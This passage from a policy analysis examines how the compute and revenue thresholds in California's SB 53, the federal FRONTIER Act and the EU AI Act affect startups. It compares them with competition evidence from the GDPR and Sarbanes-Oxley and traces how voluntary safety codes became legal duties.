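The final version covered a model only if it exceeded both the compute threshold and the cost threshold. At the prices above, $100 million buys 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and 8 × 10²⁶ in 2030, so the cost threshold would have kept exempting startups without being updated. It would also have exempted a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train. SB 53 has no cost threshold, so its basic duties will reach more startups as prices fall.

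### Sacks and the 10²⁵ threshold

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates mostly called it too weak (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, attacked it for covering too many companies. In a post on October 17, he asked whether 10²⁵ operations was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

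Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Dario Amodei called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes, he objected that the 10²⁵ threshold is about a hundred times below the leading models, and that richer labs could absorb the resulting costs more easily than small developers.

A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is well below the compute used to train leading models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, a leading model released in 2023, so the threshold covers models trained with about half that compute. Training Grok-3 had taken 46 times the threshold by February 2025.

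Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to companies that meet both the compute threshold and a financial test, which is more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as calling the draft bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". If the bill keeps the financial test, a startup with $80 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10²⁷ operations.

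Jack Clark had given a similar answer when Sacks first accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect startups, could benefit "the entire ecosystem" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*, 2025).

The financial test resolves most of Sacks's objection. Anthropic's rule would still cover an established software company that earns $600 million from AI features and spends $5 million training its own model at just over 10²⁵ operations, even though that company is nowhere near the frontier. Such cases will become more common as training gets cheaper and more companies earn money from AI. "Most of Silicon Valley" still looks like an exaggeration, because few companies there have $500 million in AI revenue, and those that do aren't the startups Sacks wants to protect. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would exempt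 the software company for now, but it would also exempt any large developer that built a dangerous model with less compute.

Sacks's argument applies better to the EU, which applies the 10²⁵ threshold without a financial test. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and prominent advocate of AI safety, also supported revising the threshold.

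### Who can move the thresholds

A legislature can correct for cheaper computing by letting someone update the numbers. California, Congress and the EU have chosen different arrangements:

| Rule | Who can change the thresholds | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Up or down | Recommendations every year from January 2027 |
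| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up or down | When necessary |

In making its recommendations, the California Department of Technology has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These aims can conflict, because a developer can plan its training compute but outsiders have trouble checking it, as the wide margins of error in Epoch AI's estimates show. The department must also follow federal definitions where they fit the purposes of SB 53. It collected public comments until June 2026. The legislature doesn't have to adopt the recommendations and could leave the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in place for years.

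Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would set thresholds that cover only the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists the factors to weigh, including inflation, the cost of training, and advances in hardware and algorithms. Better algorithms make smaller models more capable, which may be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary would be allowed only to raise it.

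The power to raise the compute threshold but not lower it favors small developers if the Under Secretary uses it. With compute prices halving every two years, the Under Secretary would have to double the threshold at each two-yearly review to keep the cost of reaching it at $50 million. An increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication and wouldn't cancel duties that had already arisen. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that the office responsible would be unprepared and underpowered. If that is right, reviews might happen late or change little, and more startups would enter the lowest tier.

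The European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. It planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, despite requests from experts and governments. This power therefore did little for Mistral in the years when the threshold was going out of date.

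Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but it can argue at the same time that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. A small company would have to pay for the tests and lawyers needed to make that case. A higher threshold wouldn't guarantee an exemption either, because the Commission can designate models for other reasons. In guidance on AI agents, the Commission suggests that a model's autonomy or use of tools could be decisive.

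### Startups that modify someone else's model

Many startups adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks cites Mira Murati's Thinking Machines and the coding startup Cursor, which both took the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. Whether a law with a compute threshold covers such a company depends on whether it counts the compute used to train the original model or only the compute the company used itself.

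Suppose a startup takes an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and spends about $25 million on another 5 × 10²⁵ to improve it. California wouldn't treat the startup as a frontier developer, because it has used only half of the threshold itself. Under SB 1047, the startup's work would have met the tests for fine-tuning, which were at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a cost of more than $10 million. But the bill would have covered the startup only if the original model had also cost more than $100 million to train. At the prices above, a model trained in 2024 would have met that condition, at about $120 million, but one trained in 2026 would not, at about $60 million.

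The EU would probably cover the startup whatever the original model cost. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The startup's modification uses 42%, and because the original model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the startup would take on systemic-risk duties for its version. Companies that start from larger models can add more compute before this rule applies. A startup could add more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations to a model trained with 10²⁷ without exceeding one third, but only 10²⁴ to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴.

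The FRONTIER Act, like California's law, counts fine-tuning together with the original training run, but it is less explicit that the developer must have used that much compute itself. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a frontier developer as any entity that has "trained, or initiated training of," a frontier model. A court might decide that fine-tuning doesn't count as training one, but a cautious startup would probably pay a lawyer for advice. Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's wording.

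### Open models and affiliated companies

Open-source developers can lose the EU's exemption from documentation duties as training gets cheaper and they use more compute, because the exemption ends once a model carries systemic risk. An open-source startup that goes from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ training operations crosses the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk, so it takes on the documentation duties and the systemic-risk duties at once.

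The American definitions make no exception for open models, but their financial thresholds may still help open developers, because companies that give their models away often have little revenue. The FRONTIER Act's transparency duty, however, would apply regardless of revenue. Releasing the weights of an existing model could also require a new report, because the bill lists that as an example of a substantial modification.

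Both California and the federal bill count the finances of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue would count as large in California if a company with $600 million in revenue controlled it. The rule doesn't affect independent startups. Funding from a large technology firm wouldn't by itself make a startup large, because an investor with a minority stake usually doesn't control the company.

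The federal definition may have a gap, though. The July text describes an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another company "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might exclude a subsidiary that a parent owns directly. Congress presumably doesn't intend this, since it would give the largest companies an easy way to reduce their duties that independent startups wouldn't have.

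The two laws also measure size over different periods. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a startup that passes $500 million in March would not count as large until January. The FRONTIER Act would use the preceding 36 months, reassessed on the first day of every month. After the Act's first year, a developer would have 90 days to hire an auditor from the day it qualified as large, so a fast-growing challenger would need to prepare before it knew exactly when it would qualify.

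### Documents that customers demand

Customers can require disclosures from developers that fall below the legal thresholds. A bank that receives a safety framework and a detailed transparency report from OpenAI may ask a startup for the same documents before buying its model. Brookings raised this possibility about SB 53, and higher compute or revenue thresholds would not prevent it.

A startup that builds its product on Claude could answer these requests by passing on Anthropic's documents and explaining its own changes. One that trained its own model would have to write everything itself, so the requests would be most burdensome for startups that compete directly with Anthropic.

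A contract can also require more than the law does. A customer could insist on seeing test results that SB 53 would let a developer redact as trade secrets, and claim damages if the results proved false. The startup could negotiate or refuse, but that would be hard if the customer accounted for a large part of its sales.

Customers may have asked for much of this before SB 53, since banks and hospitals have their own reasons to check what they buy. Attributing the requests to the law would require showing that customers asked more of startups exempt from it after the largest developers began publishing the required documents. Without such a comparison, the requests are weaker evidence of entrenchment than the EU's threshold. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed Mistral beside Google and OpenAI among the companies whose models the European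 rules would cover.

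## What disclosure rules did to competition in other industries

The AI laws are too new for researchers to have measured their effect on competition, but economists have studied two older sets of rules closely. One is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and governs how organizations use personal data. The other is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that requires public companies to check their financial controls and requires those above a certain size to pay an auditor to check them too.

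### Websites and their suppliers

A typical website uses outside companies to sell advertising, count visitors and play videos, and many of these suppliers collect data about the visitors. Under the GDPR, the website's owner can share legal responsibility for what a supplier does with that data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a cautious owner has good reason to use fewer suppliers.

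Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used when someone visited from France. They checked just before GDPR enforcement began on May 25, 2018, and repeatedly for the rest of the year. Within a week of enforcement, the average number of suppliers per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15%. Websites mostly kept the largest suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

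Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. Johnson and colleagues found that the index rose 17% for all website suppliers, from 146 to 171, and 25% in advertising, from 348 to 436. These percentage increases are large, but both scores stayed far below 2,500, the level above which American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated.

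Google and Facebook also lost customers. The share of websites using Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78% to 72%. The two companies' market shares rose because smaller suppliers lost even more.

By the end of 2018, the overall index was only 0.6% above its starting level, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The effect may have been temporary, or websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement, since regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until late 2020. The use of suppliers had also been growing before the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, because websites outside Europe changed their behavior too, so they trust the one-week figures more than the later ones. But a change measured after one week is weak evidence of lasting entrenchment.

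*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months afterwards, so it could account for existing trends. It found a much smaller increase in the concentration index, from about 951 to 967, or 1.7%. The index starts higher than in the other study because this one counted all of Google's services as one company.

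Google's share of the market rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. Squaring the two shares gives about 881 before and 897 after, so Google's gain accounts for essentially the whole increase of 16 points. Peukert and colleagues don't claim that the GDPR caused all of this, since other events may have coincided with it. As a check, they looked at piracy websites, which they expected to ignore the law, and found no significant change in the suppliers those sites used.

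### Apps and startup funding

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Around the time the GDPR took effect, the number of available apps fell by about a third and the rate of new app releases fell by 47%. The researchers estimated that the loss of new apps would, in the long run, leave consumers in this market about a third worse off.

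The study found no suitable comparison group for EU developers. In the year after the GDPR, 42% of their apps disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps from developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. This may be because the GDPR also applies to foreign developers with European users, or something else may have been removing apps everywhere.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google, rather than the GDPR, caused the Play Store's loss of apps in 2018. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, then removed many that developers had stopped updating. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store shrank by only about a tenth in the following quarters, roughly as it had before.

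This seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. It does less to weaken the finding about new apps, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's cleanup had no effect. But a drop in new apps doesn't show that the largest developers gained market share, which the study did not set out to measure.

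Investors also became more cautious. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, monthly deals for EU technology companies fell by 26% relative to those for American ones. First investments in new companies fell by about 18%. The decline was steeper for companies selling to consumers (23%) than for those selling to businesses (12%).

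The comparison with the United States is an advantage over the app study, but it can exaggerate Europe's loss. Suppose each region has 100 deals a month and investors move ten of them from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 90 deals and the United States has 110, so European deals have fallen by 18% relative to American ones, although Europe has lost only 10% of its deals.

The difference between foreign and domestic investors suggests that uncertainty was part of the problem. Foreign investors' deals in EU companies fell by 22% relative to the United States, while deals by investors from the company's own country fell by 12%. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors could more easily judge how strictly regulators would enforce the law. A follow-up study by Jia, Jin and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American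 investors relied more on joint deals, particularly ones led by EU investors, and that this made up for part of the decline.

### How much of the effect came from paperwork

The GDPR requires companies to keep records and appoint data protection officers, but it also limits what they can do with personal data. A law like California's SB 53 requires documents and reports without restricting what a developer may use to train its model. The GDPR studies are therefore relevant to AI disclosure rules only to the extent that paperwork, rather than the limits on data use, caused the effects they found.

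In the supplier market, the limits on data seem to have mattered more. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by 19% among suppliers that probably used personal data, but by less than 6% among the others. Peukert and colleagues' figures for Google follow a similar pattern:

| Type of service | Google's share before the GDPR | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Analytics | 39.4% | +1.4 |
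| Advertising | 27.1% | +0.4 |
| Hosting and programming tools | 70.6% | −0.4 |
| Video and audio players | 75.8% | −1.1 |

Google gained in the two markets that depend most on tracking people and lost a little in the others. If record-keeping had been the main burden, large suppliers should have gained more evenly.

Paperwork was a bigger complaint among app developers. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 developers in Germany, of whom 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge and 48% named additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. But data limits also hurt these developers. Among those who earned money from advertising, 38% said their revenue had fallen. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location, were about twice as likely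 to disappear within a quarter as those that didn't. The survey can't show how many apps would have survived if the GDPR had required only documents.

Legal risk may also have helped Google. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large suppliers partly because they expected better compliance from them. A hospital choosing between OpenAI and a startup might think the same way. But SB 53 does not make the hospital liable for a developer's mistakes, whereas the GDPR can hold a website responsible for mistakes its suppliers make.

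### What an audit requirement cost

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is closer to the AI laws because it mainly requires companies to document and check their own procedures. Congress passed the act after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 404(a), a public company's managers must assess each year whether its internal controls would prevent or catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Under Section 404(b), an outside auditor must also test those controls.

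Regulators first applied Section 404 in 2004 to companies with a public float of at least $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares that insiders don't hold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept postponing the requirements for smaller companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the outside audit.

This allowed Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, to compare companies that had to comply against similar ones that could wait. The rule led companies to report earnings more conservatively, but it imposed real costs and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, report that an earlier version of Iliev's study found that audit fees doubled for small companies in their first year of compliance.

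This comparison has two weaknesses. Companies could influence which side of the line they were on, and Iliev suspected that some had manipulated their float to avoid the rule. The first year was also unusually expensive, because companies had little guidance and many needed auditors at the same time.

Regulators expected the cost of complying with Section 404(b) to fall with experience. Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors tested this by studying companies with public floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015, and summarized their results on a Columbia Law School blog. Over the whole period, compliance raised audit fees by about 50% and overhead by about 25%. The extra cost shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to roughly its early level after regulators began inspecting auditors' work on internal controls more closely. The professors found no evidence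 that the audits made financial statements more reliable.

*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found a smaller increase. When a company lost its exemption, its audit fees typically rose by $219,000, or 13%, and leveled off the next year. The GAO looked at only 96 companies and warns that its results don't apply to public companies in general. The companies that lost their exemption may also have been better able to pay, because the data come from 2019 to 2023 and the SEC exempted more low-revenue companies in 2020.

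All of these studies found that an outside audit costs small companies more relative to their size. But they measure fees, overhead and share prices, so they can't show whether larger competitors took customers from the small companies. A company can lose market value because its auditor is expensive and still sell just as much.

### Companies that stayed small to keep an exemption

A size exemption protects small companies but can give them a reason not to grow. Gao and colleagues tested whether this happened by comparing companies below the $75 million float with companies that already had to comply and had a total market value under $150 million. They checked whether the differences between the two groups had changed since 1999 to 2001, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, to remove any differences that had always existed between smaller and larger companies.

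After 2003 the exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, relative to the comparison group. They also published more bad news and reported lower earnings in their second fiscal quarter. The SEC measured a company's float on the last business day of that quarter, so a lower share price then could keep the company under the limit. Companies further below the limit did less of this, as one would expect if they were trying to keep the exemption.

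Gao and colleagues could not tell why managers wanted to avoid the rule. Some may have thought it would waste shareholders' money, while others may have disliked having an auditor look closely at how they ran the company. The incentive to stay below the threshold was also unusually strong because a company that crossed it could not easily go back. Until December 2005, a company could go back only after both its float and its revenue had stayed below $25 million for two years.

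In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) used the same kind of behavior to estimate what regulation costs. If a rule that begins at $75 million is expensive, unusually many companies should have floats just below that figure. How many companies hold down their floats, and by how much, indicates what they would pay to avoid the rule. The researchers found this bunching at several thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. They estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value, or $41 million for a company worth $1 billion.

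That is a large cost, but it covers much more than one audit and includes anything managers dislike about the rules. The same research found that regulation explains little of the long decline in the number of American public companies. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Ewens and colleagues explain that the rules affect a private company's decision to go public more than a public company's decision to leave the stock market. Much of the cost comes at the beginning and can't be recovered.

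### Why the smallest companies don't always pay most

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses data on American workers' occupations and tasks from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each employer's wage bill spent on complying with regulation of all kinds. The average was 1.34%. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at both smaller and larger ones. If compliance cost every company the same fixed amount, the share would instead be highest at the smallest companies.

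Exemptions are one likely reason, since many rules don't apply to a company with ten employees. Regulators may also monitor such a small company less closely. A company with 500 employees is usually too large for most exemptions but can't spread the cost over tens of thousands of staff.

The result contradicts the claim that regulation always burdens the smallest companies most, but not the evidence that small companies that had to comply with Section 404 paid proportionately more. Because the result is based on wages, it may miss much of what small companies pay outside lawyers and auditors. It also excludes companies that the rules kept from opening.

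For AI developers, the equivalent of the 500-employee company is one that has just become "large" under California's law or the FRONTIER Act. A startup below the threshold may pay much less to comply, even as a share of its budget. Critics should therefore worry more about entrenchment's effect on a company with $600 million in revenue than on one with $6 million.

An exemption based on size can also leave some costs in place. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has important indirect costs that may not depend on a company's size. Exempting small companies from an audit saves them the auditor's fee, but other companies may still bear costs that legislators never considered.

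### Where disclosure helped newcomers or changed little

European accounting rules are the best example of disclosure increasing competition. They require companies above certain sizes to publish their financial statements. The thresholds vary by country, so the rules cover a larger share of an industry in some countries than in others. Matthias Breuer used these differences in *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation?* (2021) and found more competition where a larger share of companies had to publish. One plausible reason is that published accounts show outsiders which markets are profitable and which companies are struggling.

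An AI safety framework gives a challenger much less useful information, since it doesn't show which customers are profitable. A disclosure law would help challengers more if it required companies to publish information that competitors can use, and companies would oppose it more strongly for the same reason.

The GDPR also created business for companies that help websites comply with privacy rules. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of these companies more than doubled by the end of 2018, though from a very low level. AI audit requirements could similarly create business for independent evaluators. That would add new companies to the industry, but they would check OpenAI's work rather than compete with it.

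Concentration didn't rise everywhere either. Without Google and Facebook, the concentration index for website suppliers fell by 6% in the first week. In the small market for "native" advertisements, which imitate the articles around them, websites that had to choose usually dropped the leading company, Taboola. That result is based on only 23 choices, and the market had become more concentrated by the end of the year.

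RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act raised accounting and auditing costs for companies of every size and had both good and bad effects on small ones. It summarizes a book chapter on compliance costs, share prices and companies' decisions to leave the stock market. According to the chapter, nobody yet knew which effects would matter more.

### Which case is closest to frontier AI

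| Rule | Who must comply | Treatment of small companies | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Websites, app developers and many other businesses | No general exemption | Limits on using personal data, plus records |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 404(b) | Public companies | Exempt below float and revenue thresholds | A yearly outside audit of financial controls |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Lighter duties below $500 million in revenue | Published documents and incident reports |
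| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | No revenue test | Model testing, risk reduction, security, records and incident reports |

Section 404 most resembles the American AI laws because it requires companies to document and check what they do, and exempts small ones. The SEC's 2020 exemption is especially close to the AI laws' financial thresholds. It was meant partly for biotechnology companies, which can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars while spending years developing a product that earns nothing. An AI laboratory with a large budget and few sales is in much the same position.

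The difference is the scale of the costs. The $219,000 increase that the GAO found comes to $657,000 over three years, less than a tenth of a percent of the $1 billion that a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act must have spent on AI. An audit of catastrophic risks would probably cost more than an audit of financial controls, but even at 20 times the price it would be about 1.3% of that spending. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so for a developer worth $10 billion it would be a smaller percentage than Ewens and colleagues' 4.1%, or less than $410 million.

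An AI developer would also find it harder to stay below a threshold on purpose. A public company could lower its float on the one day that counted, but California measures revenue over a whole year. If compliance costs $5 million a year and a developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, a developer expecting $510 million in revenue could turn away just over $10 million in sales to stay below $500 million. It would lose about $2 million in profit and avoid the $5 million compliance cost. Above $525 million in expected revenue, this would no longer save money. A fast-growing startup would pass through that range in a few weeks, though it might still delay signing a contract until January.

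The EU AI Act has more in common with the GDPR, because it makes developers reduce risks as well as report them and doesn't exempt those with little revenue. Jia and colleagues' findings on venture capital are therefore more relevant to Mistral than to a startup in San Francisco. An American investor who is unsure how the Commission will enforce the AI Act may prefer to fund a company at home. But the GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many startups sold or depended on, so the AI Act's effect on investment could be much smaller.

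None of these industries has as few competitors as frontier AI. The supplier studies covered a market with hundreds of companies, where losing one small supplier barely changes the index. If five AI developers shared a market equally, the index would be 2,000. If one of them left and the others split its customers equally, the index would rise to 2,500. A rule that rarely deters anyone could still matter a great deal if it deterred one of the few companies able to challenge the leaders. We can't learn how likely that is from studies of average effects across thousands of companies.

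## How voluntary codes turn leading firms' practices into requirements

A rule can favor incumbents even without a high fee if it requires what they already do. Leading companies adopt a practice for their own reasons, for example testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A voluntary code records the practice, and later a law requires it. By then the incumbents have the staff, tests and documents, so the law adds little to their spending, while a newcomer has to set everything up.

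Suppose a safety program costs $12 million to set up and $4 million a year to run. An incumbent that already has one might pay lawyers another $200,000 when the law begins to require it. A newcomer would pay $16 million in its first year. If the newcomer would have built the same program three years later anyway, the law adds only three years of running costs, or $12 million, plus the interest on paying for the set-up early. The size of the incumbents' advantage therefore depends on how much sooner the law makes a newcomer build the program.

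### From the White House to Sacramento

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

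At least three of the 16 companies already had such a framework. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind released its own version a few days before the summit. The Seoul commitments asked the other companies, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, to do something similar.

California's SB 53 then made the framework a legal duty for large developers. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, saying it would "formalize practices" the company already followed. It also wanted later rules to require more detail about developers' tests and safeguards, which it said it already shared. Complying with such a law would again cost Anthropic less than it would cost a company starting from nothing.

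The most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, the promise to stop if a model is too dangerous, did not become law in California. SB 53 holds a developer to that promise only if the developer has written it into its own framework.

The federal FRONTIER Act would tie industry practice to the law more directly. Under the U.S. House text, a large developer's framework would have to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" industry approaches and best practices. The Under Secretary of Commerce would review the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year, so a method leading companies adopted in 2027 could become compulsory soon afterwards.

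Another voluntary agreement may eventually become binding. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and have a board committee review the results. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the accord has no legal force, but the accord's text suggests that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time. If Congress did so, a later challenger would have to find an auditor, which the signatories would already have.

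### How the EU wrote its code

The EU turned practices into rules through a more formal process. The AI Act sets broad duties for model providers, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk.

Work on the code began in July 2024 and ended with its publication on July 10, 2025. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 people from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and governments took part. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting through three rounds of consultation, with 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions. AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald and former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake chaired the work on the safety chapter.

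Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission justified these by saying that the code was mainly addressed to providers. In its call for participants, it had promised to be open about the discussions, for example by giving everyone the minutes.

Most other participants had much less contact with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, describes meetings in which participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked, but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources told the two groups that they had never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society organizations got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said they heard then that only minor changes were still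 possible.

Fifteen of the invited providers, nearly half, were American, but the list also included smaller European developers such as Mistral. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a Commission spokesperson who denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to participate through the same channels.

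That denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of separate workshops. But there was good reason to hold them, because the chairs needed to know whether developers could carry out the measures. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous sources, so its account of the missing minutes is less certain than its account of who was invited.

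Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office organize the process. One was CEPS, the think tank that had led the Commission's earlier study of compliance costs. Its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Another, Wavestone, had won an award as a Microsoft partner. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultants mostly prepared meetings and summarized comments, but summarizing hundreds of submissions can affect which ones the drafters notice.

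Access may have become more unequal near the end of drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in June that the Commission had shown the latest version only to a few leading American companies and had met with them privately. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official.

A laboratory founded in 2026 could not have sent anyone to these meetings. Even a perfectly fair process would have had this limitation, because future competitors can't comment on a draft.

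### What changed between drafts

Successive drafts became less demanding in several places:

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that signatories must assess (second draft) | A risk for "potential consideration" (third draft) |
| Training data bought or taken from others | Check that it respects copyright | Make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
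| Use of a model to infringe copyright | Prohibited | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |
| Safety and security commitments | 16 (third draft) | 10 (final version) |

Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change on discrimination, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that their confidential papers used identical wording. This is stronger evidence of influence than most of what critics cite, because it links a specific request to a specific change. It still can't show that the requests caused the change. According to Dawn, EU officials rejected the claim that industry pressure had weakened the code.

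Drafters can merge two commitments into one without removing any work, so the fall from 16 commitments to 10 is weak evidence that the code became less demanding. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) listed model evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity among the code's measures, and all three are in the final version.

These changes fit the theory that incumbents seek weaker rules for themselves. The softer copyright terms don't disadvantage newcomers, though, because they also help a startup that can't afford to investigate every dataset it uses. The code's definition of good practice is the part most likely to put newcomers at a disadvantage.

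### A standard that the leaders set

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines "best practice" as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best ways to assess and reduce those risks "at any given point in time". Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate their models. If OpenAI and Google develop a better test for dangerous biological knowledge and other leading providers accept it, a small developer may have to adopt it too, even if nobody amends the code.

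A newcomer also has to act sooner than the incumbents did. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published its safety framework nine months later. Under the code, a signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and no more than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model meets the systemic-risk threshold. Since the code allows two weeks for that notification, a company could have as little as six weeks to finish its framework after learning that its model will pass the threshold, though it would be sensible to start earlier.

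A newcomer has to prepare more than the framework. By the time it releases the model, it must also give the AI Office a report justifying its decision to proceed. The report must include the results of relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The company also needs a system for handling serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

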